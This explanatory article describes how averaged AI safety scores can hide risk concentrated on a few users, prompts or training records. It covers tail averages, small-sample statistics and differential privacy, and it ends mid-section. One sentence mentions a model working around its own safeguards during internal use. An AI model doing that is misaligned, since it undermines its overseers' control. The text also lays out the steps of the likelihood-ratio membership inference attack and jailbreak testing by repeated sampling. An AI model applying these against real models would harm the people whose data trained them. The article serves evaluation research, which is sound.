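# Aggregate safety scores and the individuals who bear concentrated risk

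## What an aggregate safety score is and what it can hide

An aggregate safety score is a single number that averages an AI model's results over all the users, records or prompts (the text a user enters) in a test. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to compare models. Typical examples are the share of harmful requests that a chatbot declines and the success rate of an attack that tries to recover private training data. Most of these scores are for language models, which learn from very large collections of text and write answers to prompts.

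An average doesn't show how results vary across people or inputs. A model can have a good score while a few of its users, or of the people whose data it was trained on, face many times the average risk. Concentrated risk is risk that falls mostly on a small share of people or inputs, whatever the average is.

### From prompts to a percentage

An aggregate safety score is the average of the marks a judge gives a model's results on a set of test items. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report that accompanied the model's release in September, contains a typical example for refusals. Anthropic tested the model on harmful prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages, graded the responses, and reported the share that did not facilitate the requested harm. That share was 94.67% when testers reached the model directly through its programming interface and 99.53%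 on the claude.ai website, where standing instructions from Anthropic precede every conversation. A companion test used harmless prompts about sensitive subjects to measure over-refusal, which means declining a request that the model should have answered. The over-refusal rate was 0% through the programming interface and 0.34% on claude.ai.

So the bare model failed on about one harmful prompt in 19, and the failures were not spread evenly across policy areas. Fable 5.1 scored 1.67 points below Anthropic's previous release, Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic traced most of that gap to a single area, illegal substances. If the 16 areas held equal numbers of prompts, an area responsible for just half of the gap would have dropped by about 13 points. Anthropic reports the 94.67% with a margin of ±0.73 points, but a margin like that describes how precisely the test measured the average, not how far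 the score for illegal substances lies from those for the other 15 areas.

Tests of harmful output often count the failures instead. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five downloadable models 313 harmful questions from StrongREJECT, a public test set. A separate model scored each answer on a five-point scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. They first took one answer per question, built by choosing the most likely next word at every step. On that test, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, failed on five of the 313 questions, or 1.6%.

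Evaluators choose the judge as well as the 0.75 cut-off. In an experiment in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model answered each of 50 harmful requests 100 times. The share of requests with at least one failure was 100% under one judge, 80% under another and 50% under a third. Part of the problem is that a judge may count any answer without refusal wording as dangerous, even if the text is incoherent.

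For privacy leakage, the test items are records. The usual test is a membership inference attack, which tries to tell from a model's outputs whether a given record, such as a patient's file, was in its training data. The attack scores a mix of records that the model trained on (members) and records that it never saw (non-members). A common summary is the AUC, the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If the attack can't tell 990 of 1,000 members from non-members but scores the other ten above every non-member, the AUC is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.505. Anyone who saw only that figure would conclude that the attack barely works, even though it identifies ten people without error.

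In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard test sets for comparing models) and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of tests passed or failed. Only 36 distinguish degrees of harm. The reviewers also warn against reading these proportions as probabilities of harm in real use, because real users send a different mix of prompts from the one in the test set. They calculate that two systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in implied real-world risk once the frequency of each kind of prompt is included. Anthropic's 94.67% therefore does not mean that 5.33% of actual conversations go wrong.

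### What the rate counts

The unit of analysis is what a rate's denominator counts: messages, prompts, conversations, records or people. Changing the unit changes the rate, even when the failures stay the same. For example, suppose a service has 1,000 users who each hold ten conversations of 20 replies, and 40 of the 200,000 replies are harmful.

| Where the 40 harmful replies go | Per reply | Per conversation | Per person |
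|---|---|---|---|
| One each to 40 different people | 0.02% | 0.4% | 4% |
| Five in each of eight conversations, all with the same two people | 0.02% | 0.08% | 0.2% |

The per-reply rate doesn't show the difference. Counting the people affected isn't enough by itself either, because the per-person rate is lower in the bottom row, where two people receive 20 harmful replies each. A tester also has to record how many harmful replies each person receives.

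Real figures differ in the same way. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear among 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users but in 0.01% of messages. Units can also change within one document. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic counts prompts in the refusal test, whole conversations in the tests where a simulated user pushes the model over several turns, and single monitored outputs for cases in which the model worked around its own safeguards during internal use. Because the units differ, readers cannot add these rates together or rank them against one another.

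A judge that reads one message at a time may miss the harm altogether. OpenAI acknowledges that signs of danger in a sensitive conversation can be subtle and scattered over many messages. Yet 68% of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed rely on isolated prompt-and-answer pairs.

When a longer test groups its conversations into scenarios, the overall score can hide whether a model has a severe weakness in one scenario or a slight weakness across many. Anthropic's test for covert influence campaigns, for example, has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. A model that failed all ten conversations in one scenario would score 93.75%, and so would a model that failed one conversation in each of ten scenarios.

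### Two models with the same score

Two hypothetical models, A and B, each serve a million users and give a harmful answer in 0.1% of conversations. Every user of Model A faces that same 0.1% risk in each conversation. With Model B, 5,000 users (0.5%) face a 10% risk in each conversation, while the other 995,000 face about 0.05%.

If each user has one conversation, each model produces about 1,000 harmful conversations. Under Model A, roughly five of these occur among any given 5,000 users. Under Model B, 500 occur among the 5,000 exposed users. Half of the harmful conversations therefore fall on one user in 200, and each of those users is about 200 times as likely as any other user to have one.

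If p₁, p₂, …, p_N are the risks that each of N users runs in a conversation, the aggregate score is (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N, so any two lists of N risks with the same sum produce the same score. When two models both score 0.1%, one conversation with a randomly chosen user has a 0.1% chance of harm under either model. A larger test of the same kind can't tell the models apart, because ten thousand such conversations will turn up about ten failures for each, and a hundred thousand will only estimate the 0.1% more precisely.

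To tell the models apart, a tester needs to know something about the users, such as a trait that the 5,000 share. Failing that, it helps to know which conversations belong to the same person. With two independent conversations per user, Model A would harm about one person twice, and Model B about 50. A tester who has an estimate of each user's risk can also compute a tail average, the mean risk among the 1% of users at highest risk, which is 0.1% for Model A and about 5% for Model B.

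### Where risk concentrates

Model B's 5,000 exposed users might share a language or an illness, or they might share nothing that a tester could name. The kind of test that will find them depends on which of these is true.

When risk concentrates in a group, the tester can score each defined group separately. The standard historical example is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial facial analysis systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The systems erred on at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and on up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. An overall accuracy figure can easily hide errors like these if the group is small. If darker-skinned women were 5% of a test set and the error rate were 0.8% for everyone else, a system that misjudged 34.7% of those women would still be right about 97.5% of the time. Worst-group evaluation guards against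 this by reporting the result for the group with the worst score. But a group's score is an average too. According to MIT News, two of the systems had error rates above 46% for women with the darkest skin type in the study, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

Refusals can also fall mostly on one group. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the announcement of an earlier model, reported that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average, and that a less capable model then answers instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Vals AI met refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Both figures can be right, because most people never raise these subjects, while professionals in either field raise them all day. The near-100% figure probably overstates how often a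 biologist would be refused, since test questions differ from ordinary work, but a biologist can learn almost nothing about their own refusal rate from the 5% average. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had cut the biology blocks by about 85%.

Scores can also hide the risk to a group before anyone averages them, if the judge doesn't know who is asking. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a model rate health and financial advice, first for a generic user and then with a description of a particular person. Answers that scored 5 out of 7 for the generic user scored 3 for highly vulnerable people. The generic rating is already a kind of average, so breaking down the scores later can't recover the differences between users.

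Risk can instead be concentrated in one person or one record. The ten exposed members in the AUC example need not share an age, hospital or diagnosis, and each may just have an unusual file. Grouping the results by age and sex would spread the ten across several groups and dilute their results again, so worst-group evaluation would likely miss them. Finding them requires a separate score for each record, or for each person across all their records, as in patient-level audits of medical models.

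Finally, an aggregate score can hide a prompt that fails only occasionally. Chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. A prompt's query-level risk is the probability that a randomly sampled answer to it is harmful. A prompt with a query-level risk of one in 1,000 will pass a one-answer test 999 times out of 1,000. When Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 random answers to each of their 313 questions, the share of questions with at least one harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.6% to 74%. Somebody who asks one of those questions once will usually get a safe reply. But the original pass rate of 98.4% combined prompts that never failed in 10,000 tries with prompts that fail occasionally, and those occasional failures matter most to the people who send such prompts most often.

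### When an average is enough

For Model A, the average fully describes the risk because each user's own risk is 0.1%. Splitting the score by group or person would add only sampling noise. Averaging is also harmless when risks are nearly equal, since few decisions would depend on the difference between, say, 0.08% and 0.12%. But the average doesn't show whether risks are nearly equal, so someone has to measure their spread first.

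An average is also enough when only the total amount of harm matters. The expected number of harmful conversations equals the number of conversations times the average rate, however unevenly the risk is spread, so Models A and B both produce about 1,000. The same calculation works for very rare failures. Angell and colleagues point out that if each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, a service that handles a million queries a day will produce about one a day. A company deciding how many incident reviewers to hire needs little more than this expected total.

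The multiplication assumes that the tested prompts resemble real use. Judging safety by the total alone also assumes that harms add up, so that a twentieth harmful reply to one person counts the same as a first harmful reply to someone else. That is plausible for minor errors, but much less plausible for a user in a mental health crisis, because repeated bad advice may do more damage to that one person than the same replies would do spread across 20 people.

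## Theory of when an average misleads

The mean is only one way to summarize individual risks in a single number. Three alternatives, the worst-group risk, the quantile and the tail average, take some account of how the risk is spread. Models A and B illustrate how the four measures differ. All of A's users run a 0.1% risk in each conversation, while 5,000 of B's million users run a 10% risk and the rest run about 0.05%.

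### Four summaries of the same risks

Let p₁, p₂, …, p_N be the risks of N users, sorted from highest to lowest.

- The mean is m = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N.
- The worst-group risk is the largest of m₁, …, m_G, where the tester has divided the users into G named groups and m_g is the mean risk in group g.
- The quantile q_a is the lowest value that at most a share a of users exceed. With a = 1%, it is the 99th percentile.
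- The tail average T_a is the mean risk of the share a of users at highest risk: T_a = (p₁ + … + p_k) / k, where k = aN.

In finance, the tail average is called conditional value at risk (CVaR) and is usually labeled by the share of outcomes it excludes, so "CVaR at 95%" means the average of the worst 5%.

| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Worst-group risk, groups split by the trait that the 5,000 share | 0.1% | 10% |
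| Worst-group risk, groups split by an unrelated trait | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Quantile, a = 1% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Tail average, a = 1% | 0.1% | 5.0% |

Comparing the models by quantile ranks them in the wrong order. Model B's exposed users are only 0.5% of the total, so they all lie beyond the 99th percentile, and the quantile is the low risk of everyone else. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, prefer the tail average because a quantile doesn't measure how bad outcomes are beyond it.

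A low mean limits how many users can face a high risk. If the mean risk is m, the share of users who face a risk of τ or more can't exceed m/τ, because otherwise they alone would push the mean above m (Markov's inequality). With a mean of 0.1%, at most 1% of users can face a risk of 10% or more, and under Model B 0.5% do. A cap on the mean can still permit a high risk for a small group. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove this in *Beyond Average Safety* for developers who train a model further and cap the average loss of safety on a set of test prompts. In their proof, a share α of the prompts has a loss just above the threshold τ and the rest have a loss of zero. The average is then barely more than ατ, so any cap above ατ permits it.

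### Why the tail average needs no named groups

Worst-group evaluation finds Model B's problem only if the tester already knows which trait matters. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, instead look for the highest average risk in any possible subgroup that makes up at least a fraction *a* of the population. A known result from the mathematics of financial risk shows that this maximum equals the tail average T_a.

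Of Model B's million users, the 10,000 at highest risk have the highest average risk of any group that size, because replacing any of them with other users can't raise the average. Their average is T_a for a = 1%, which is 5.0%. A larger group would have to include users at the same or lower risk, so its average can't be higher. Therefore no group of 10,000 or more users has a mean risk above 5.0%, whatever its members have in common.

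Li and colleagues also run the calculation in reverse, fixing the highest acceptable risk and computing the smallest share of users at which the worst subgroup still meets it. They call this share a certificate of robustness. If the limit is 1%, the certificate for Model B is about 5.2%, which means every group of at least 52,000 users has an average risk of 1% or less, but some smaller groups exceed that. Model A meets the limit for groups of any size.

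But a test only records whether each conversation went wrong, and sorting those outcomes doesn't reveal who is exposed to the risk. Models A and B both fail in 0.1% of conversations, so the average failure rate in the worst 1% of conversations is 10% for both. Li and colleagues treat this as the central difficulty. They choose attributes that might matter, such as age, income or prompt length, and use part of the data to fit a model that predicts the loss from those attributes. They then sort the remaining data by predicted risk, average the predictions for the highest-risk share, and correct that average by the mean gap between actual and predicted losses in that subgroup.

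The tester can use this method without defining groups, but still needs data on people's attributes. If Model B's 5,000 exposed users share an illness and the tester records only country and age, every predicted risk may come out near 0.1%. The computation is also hard. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, a tester can define about 3.5 billion subgroups by requiring, excluding or ignoring each one. According to *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024), Kearns and colleagues showed that finding the disadvantaged subgroups is equivalent to a learning problem that researchers believe to be intractable in general. The tail average avoids searching through the subgroups, but the same difficulty arises in predicting each person's risk.

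When the attributes are informative, the method can find poor performance that an average hides. Li and colleagues applied it to four standard ways of predicting a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner for which the right dose can differ tenfold between patients. On the worst 5% of patients, the prediction loss was up to six times the average. They also compared four classifiers of satellite images, all about 60% accurate on images from before 2014. On those images, average loss favoured one of the conventional networks, while the tail average favoured a model built on CLIP, a network trained on captioned images. The CLIP model then did best on images from 2016 to 2018, with 56% accuracy compared with 51% to 53% for the other three. On African images, the hardest region, it was 38% accurate and the others were 31% to 33% accurate.

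Researchers had earlier used such measures mainly to train models. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) assumed that the groups are unknown, but that the smallest has a known minimum size. They trained a model to do well under every reweighting of its data within a set distance of the original. If that distance is large enough for the smallest group, the reweightings include one that matches each group, so no group's risk can exceed the worst case.

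Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimised the largest loss among named groups, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation. In one task, telling waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where the background usually matched the bird, ordinary training gave 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst group. In a second task, recognising hair colour, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% under both ordinary training and the new method, because both networks had fitted nearly every training image and had no group loss left to reduce. A strong penalty against overfitting raised the new method's figure to 86.7%. However, *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) tested several such methods on patient data, and none consistently beat ordinary training.

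### A hundred conversations each

Now suppose every user has 100 independent conversations, each with that user's own risk p of being harmful. The chance of at least one harmful conversation is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. For users of Model A, that is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. For users of Model B, it is almost 100% for the exposed 5,000 and 4.9% for everyone else.

| After 100 conversations per user | Model A | Model B |
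|---|---|---|
| Expected harmful conversations in total | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| People with at least one | about 95,000 | about 54,000 |
| People with three or more | about 150 | about 5,000 |
| Expected number for each of the 5,000 users at highest risk | 0.1 | 10 |

Model B harms about 41,000 fewer people, although the total is the same. This is because 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ is a concave function of p. It rises steeply at first and then flattens, since each person is counted as harmed only once. Raising someone's risk from 0.1% to 10% multiplies their expected number of harmful conversations by 100, but their chance of having at least one by only about ten. For any concave function, the average over unequal risks is lower than the value at the average risk (Jensen's inequality). For the same average risk, any concentration therefore reduces the number of people ever harmed.

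A developer that reported only the number of people affected would therefore rank Model B as safer. That ranking may be wrong if repeated harm to one person does more damage than the same harm spread over many. The number of people harmed three or more times is more than 30 times higher for Model B than for the other model.

The independence assumption probably understates the concentration. If a user who has one harmful conversation is more likely to have another, for instance because a misunderstanding carries over from one conversation to the next, the same 100,000 harmful conversations fall on fewer people.

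The average can improve over time because the exposed users leave. Hashimoto and colleagues modelled a service that retrains on data from its remaining users, who are more likely to leave when the model works badly for them. In one simulation, two groups began with 1,000 users each and nearly equal accuracy. Random fluctuations left one group slightly smaller, retraining then favoured the larger group, and after 500 rounds the smaller one had almost disappeared. In the same way, if Model B's 5,000 exposed users left, the mean risk would fall from 0.1% to 0.05% without any change to the model.

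### What small samples hide

A test of 10,000 randomly sampled prompts contains about ten from a group that sends 0.1% of all prompts. If the model handles all ten safely, its true failure rate for that group could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, which is the value of p that solves (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05.

A tester needs 299 prompts from the group without a failure to bring the upper limit down to 1%. For larger samples, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of prompts. A random test would need about 299,000 prompts to include 299 from the group. Collecting them deliberately takes far less effort, but only a tester who has already identified the group can do that.

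Groups shrink quickly as attributes are combined. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) used an evaluation set of 5,000 diabetes patients. Of these, 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and six were Hispanic women over 80. Dividing the patients by sex, four age bands and four categories of race or ethnicity gave 32 groups. Eight of these had fewer than ten patients, and almost half had fewer than 25. Evaluators commonly drop such small groups or merge them into "other", so the results no longer show separately how a model performs for the people most likely to go unnoticed.

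Readers can also mistake an inconclusive result for a reassuring one. In the same data, Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable variation between groups in the false negative rate, the share of patients needing follow-up care who weren't selected for it. They attribute this to samples too small to support a conclusion and warn against reading it as evidence of equal performance.

### When the worst group is worst by chance

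Small samples also produce false alarms. Suppose a tester scores 50 groups on 200 prompts each, and the true failure rate is 2% in every group. The expected number of failures per group is four, but the worst of the 50 groups will typically have about nine by chance. The tester would then report a worst-group rate of about 4.5%, more than double the true rate. A single group chosen in advance would have nine or more failures only 2% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the 50 groups does is 64%.

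*Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (2025) explains that when a group is selected because it came out on top, the usual estimate for that group is biased, and the usual confidence interval covers the true value less often than its stated confidence level. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that measures of inequality between groups are also biased. Both the largest gap between groups and the variance across groups come out too high on average when computed from noisy group scores.

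The simplest remedy is to test the apparent worst group again on fresh prompts. In the example, a second batch of 200 would contain four failures on average, and the group would usually no longer look unsafe. A tester without fresh prompts can split the original data, choose the group on one half and estimate its failure rate on the other. The tester has to settle on the group before looking at the second half. *Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference* (2026) presents a method for finding patients who respond best in clinical trials, which defines its subgroups on one sample and measures them on another. Picking the largest of those new measurements brings the bias back, so the method adds a further correction. Splitting also leaves less data for each step, which matters most for groups that had little to begin with.

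Partial pooling uses all the data at once. It moves each group's observed rate towards the overall rate, and moves it further for smaller groups. A standard version, empirical Bayes, multiplies the group's deviation from the overall rate by τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ² is the variance of the true rates across groups and σ² is the sampling variance of the group's observed rate. If true rates varied with a standard deviation of one percentage point, a group with 4.5% failures in 200 prompts would get an estimate of about 3.3%.

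Herlihy and colleagues use a more flexible version. Their regression predicts each group's score from its age band, sex and race, clinical averages such as the number of earlier hospital stays, and a separate term for each exact combination of age, sex and race. A penalty shrinks these terms unless the data support them. With no penalty the method reproduces the raw group scores, and with a very large one it gives every group the same score. To test the method, the researchers treated the scores from about 74,000 hospital admissions as the truth and repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 admissions. Their method and two older forms of pooling came much closer to the true scores than separate estimates did, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. The confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true score about as often as they should.

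Those results are averages over groups, so they may not hold for a group that bears concentrated risk. Pooling works well for estimating the rate of an ordinary small group but poorly for finding an exceptional one. With only ten prompts from a group, the weight on its own data in the empirical Bayes example falls to about 5%. If the group's true failure rate were 20%, its estimate would average about 2.9%, barely above the overall 2%. *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* explains that the errors of pooled estimates roughly cancel across groups, but for a group that differs sharply from the rest, intervals can miss the true value far more often than their stated error rate.

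Simultaneous confidence intervals don't require this assumption. They are wide enough that, with 95% confidence, all of them contain their groups' true rates at once. The crudest version gives each of the 50 groups a 99.9% interval. For nine failures in 200 prompts, that interval runs from about 1.1% to 11.4%. It includes the true rate of 2%, so the group isn't wrongly flagged, but it doesn't show that the group is safe, since a rate of 11% remains possible. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) reports that Cherian and Candès obtain bounds for many subgroups at once with a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data. In a safety test, missing an exposed group is usually the worse mistake, so an interval that reaches 11% is a reason to collect more prompts from that group.

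### Bounds on the tail of a language model's answers

A tail average computed from a test is an estimate based on the few worst results. A distribution-free bound adds a safety margin that is valid whatever the distribution of losses. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) uses such bounds to choose a chatbot's standing instructions. The method runs each candidate set of instructions on sample queries and gives every answer a loss, such as a toxicity score from 0 to 1. It then computes an upper bound for each candidate on a chosen summary of the losses, such as a quantile or a tail average, and discards the candidates whose bound exceeds a limit.

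One experiment compared 20 candidates on 3,500 queries and required 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of answers would score no more than 0.05 for toxicity. The candidate with the best average helpfulness broke this limit on new queries, and its answer at the 92.5th percentile of toxicity explained how to sabotage a roller coaster. The most helpful candidate among those that had met the requirement stayed within the limit.

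The simplest bound of this kind needs a lot of data to constrain the tail. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true share of answers below any given loss is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the share observed in n answers. For 3,500 answers and δ = 5%, that margin is 2.3 percentage points. Even if all 3,500 answers had a loss of zero, up to 2.3% of future answers could have the maximum loss of 1, so the upper bound on the average loss of the worst 5% would be 2.3/5, or 0.46. Zollo and colleagues used a sharper method for toxicity, with a margin that narrows towards the extremes. The 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues obtains still tighter bounds by treating the tail average as a weighted sum of the sorted losses and approximating its error by a normal distribution, but its theorem guarantees the stated confidence only as the number of prompts grows large.

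These guarantees also assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as real ones. When Zollo and colleagues applied a bound from ordinary queries to deliberately hostile ones, it failed, because the actual median toxicity was 0.00083 and the bound was 0.00078. They got a valid bound of 0.0154 by reweighting the ordinary queries to resemble the hostile ones, but it was almost 19 times the actual median. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) controls the tail average directly, but similarly assumes that test and future cases are interchangeable.

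Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, drop the assumption. Their method adjusts a safety threshold after every answer and keeps the tail average of the whole record close to a target, even if an adversary chooses the queries. After T answers, the possible excess over the target shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. This is slower than the 1/T that comparable methods achieve for the mean, because the method has to learn from the rarest events in the data.

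All of these bounds apply to the tail of answers. Models A and B have identical tails of answers, as the calculation with raw outcomes showed, so a bound on toxic answers doesn't limit the risk to any one user. To protect users, a tester would have to give the method one average loss per person, taken over many conversations. Someone also has to choose the share a, and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that no field that uses the measure seems to have an accepted procedure for choosing it.

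The tail average may add less in practice than the theory suggests. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) scored 11 language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts and computed the tail average over the worst 5%, about 45 prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a slightly higher mean risk score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.46 against 0.45) but a lower tail average (3.50 against 3.78). The two measures ranked the models identically except for this pair, so the mean alone would have been nearly sufficient for ranking them.

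The ratio of the tail average to the mean is more informative. It was about 11 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the lowest mean, and about four for Llama 3.1 405B, which had the highest. The scores are not calibrated probabilities, so these ratios are only suggestive, but they fit the expectation that once a developer has fixed the common failures, most of the remaining risk is in a few prompts.

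### When a mean conceals most

If a share s of users face k times the risk of everyone else, that group's risk is k / (1 + s(k − 1)) times the mean. For Model B, k is 199 and s is 0.5%, so the exposed users' risk is 100 times the published average. If half of all users were exposed and k were still 199, their risk would be only about twice the average, because it would make up nearly all of the average. The mean is therefore most misleading when the exposed share is small and the risk ratio is large. A small share also makes the problem harder to notice, since a random sample of users will include few exposed ones.

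Whether the same people are exposed every time matters just as much. If a different 5,000 users faced the 10% risk in each round of conversations, everyone's long-run risk would be 0.1% per conversation, the same as under Model A. Persistent causes, such as a user's language, illness or habitual subject, keep the risk on the same people.

The last condition is that nobody has identified the group at risk. Once a tester knows the relevant trait, Model B's problem is easy to find. A random test of 10,000 conversations includes about 50 with exposed users, and about five of those go wrong, compared with five of the other 9,950. A tester who doesn't know the trait could mistake the same ten failures for chance. A tail average can still reveal the problem if the recorded attributes predict who is at risk. They may not when the risk comes from one odd prompt, or from one training record that the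 model memorised because it resembles few others.

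## Retraining experiments that measure privacy risk record by record

A tester can measure how exposed a single training record is by training the same kind of model many times, including the record in only half of the runs, and checking how reliably an attacker can tell the two sets of models apart. This takes far more computation than an ordinary test, but it gives every record its own score.

### How the likelihood-ratio attack works

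*A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (Gaucher, Linder and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why a successful membership inference attack matters even though the attacker already holds the record. First, membership can itself be sensitive. In the medical study behind the original attack, belonging to one of the two groups meant having a rare condition. Second, membership inference is the simplest meaningful privacy attack, so its success can be an early sign of worse leaks, such as training data that an attacker can extract from the model.

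The attack exploits the fact that models are usually more confident about examples they trained on. Early versions applied one confidence threshold to every record, which works poorly because some records are harder than others. A model may be confident about a clear photograph of a horse whether or not it trained on that photograph. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues published in 2022, adjusts for each record's difficulty:

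1. The attacker trains many "shadow" models that imitate the target model, typically between 32 and 256, on random samples of similar data. Each record is in about half of the samples.
2. For each shadow model, the attacker notes the probability p that the model gives to the record's label and converts it to log(p/(1 − p)). On this scale the scores roughly follow a normal distribution.
3. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the scores from models that trained on the record, with mean μ_in and standard deviation σ_in, and another to the scores from models that didn't, with μ_out and σ_out.
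4. The attacker computes the target model's score s for the record and divides its likelihood under the first distribution by its likelihood under the second.
5. If this ratio exceeds a threshold, the attacker guesses that the record is a member.

Suppose a record's scores average 4 with the record in training and 1 without it, and both standard deviations are 1. If the target model's score is 3.5, that score is e³, or about 20, times as likely if the model trained on the record as if it didn't.

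The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. When the test concerns a single record, the true-positive rate is the share flagged among models that trained on the record, and the false-positive rate is the share flagged among models that didn't. The AUC summarises performance over all thresholds. The true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives shows what an attacker can achieve when false alarms have to be rare. For the record in the example, the AUC is 0.98, but the true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives is only 46%.

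### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, limits how much any one record can change the result of training. A randomised training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Let S be the set of models for which an attack answers "member", and let D be the dataset that contains the record. The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate:

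true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

This limit holds for every attack and every record, however unusual. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, an attack with a 0.1% false-positive rate can have a true-positive rate of at most 0.27%. Raising ε to 8 raises the limit to 298%, which has no effect because a true-positive rate can't exceed 100%.

A strict enough guarantee protects the whole dataset. Gaucher and colleagues give the example of n records with ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/(10n). If an attack wrongly flags a non-member with probability 1/(2n) or less, it has less than a two-in-three chance of correctly identifying even one member.

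Developers usually obtain the differential privacy guarantee with a training method called DP-SGD, which caps each record's influence on every training step and adds random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, so many researchers have proposed defences that offer no guarantee, citing failed attacks as evidence that they work. Whether an attack counts as failed depends on how the researchers score it.

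### From the average record to the most exposed one

Early studies reported an attack's accuracy or AUC over a whole dataset. Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) instead compared population subgroups in *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks*. They found that attacks succeed more often against some subgroups than others, and warned that naive estimates for small subgroups come out too high.

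Carlini and colleagues argued in 2022 that an average also doesn't show whether an attacker can identify anyone with confidence. They proposed reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which many later studies adopted. This is clearly more informative than the AUC in the earlier example of ten fully exposed members among 1,000. The AUC was only 0.505, while the true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives is about 1.1%, 11 times what guessing would achieve. But 1.1% still looks like a low risk, and it describes neither the ten members who are fully exposed nor the other 990, about whom the attacker can only guess.

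*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) proposed reporting the same rate for the most exposed record. The bound that differential privacy guarantees likewise applies to each record separately.

They also proved that a dataset-wide rate can miss a complete breach. Their imaginary "name and shame" defence publishes a 1 if one particular record, x̂, is in the training set and a 0 if it isn't. It is useless as a model, and it fully exposes one person while revealing nothing about anybody else. Yet for a dataset D with |D| records, every attack satisfies

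true-positive rate ≤ false-positive rate + 1/|D|.

The proof is easiest to follow if a coin flip decides whether each record enters the training set, and both rates are averages over many repetitions. The published digit depends only on x̂, so an attack flags any other record equally often whether or not it is a member, and those records add the same amount to both rates. The attack can flag x̂ exactly when it is a member, but x̂ is one of |D| records, so it can widen the gap between the rates by at most 1/|D|.

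With 50,000 records, the gap is at most 0.002 percentage points, too small for a tester to notice. Adding more harmless records shrinks it further without making the exposed person any safer. If the tester scores only x̂, the true-positive rate is 100% with no false positives. The defence also fails differential privacy, since the bound would hold only with δ = 1.

### One image among 50,000

Aerni and colleagues then looked for the same effect in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as trucks, birds and ships. They used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 training images. They took 64 of these as shadow models for LiRA and attacked the other 19,936, scoring every image against every model.

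Grouping the scores by model, as in earlier work, shows what share of the training images an attacker can identify from one model. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, that share averaged 4%. Grouping the scores by image shows how often an attacker can identify a particular image when a model has trained on it. For the most exposed image, that rate was 99.9%. Both figures come from the same models and the same attack.

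Choosing the highest of 50,000 rates biases the result upwards, as choosing the worst of 50 groups does. But about 10,000 models were trained on each image, so chance could shift a rate by at most a few percentage points, not raise it from 4% to 99.9%. The most exposed images are also mislabelled (people labelled "truck"), ambiguous (a bird on a car) or unusual (a boat on land).

### Why wrong labels make good canaries

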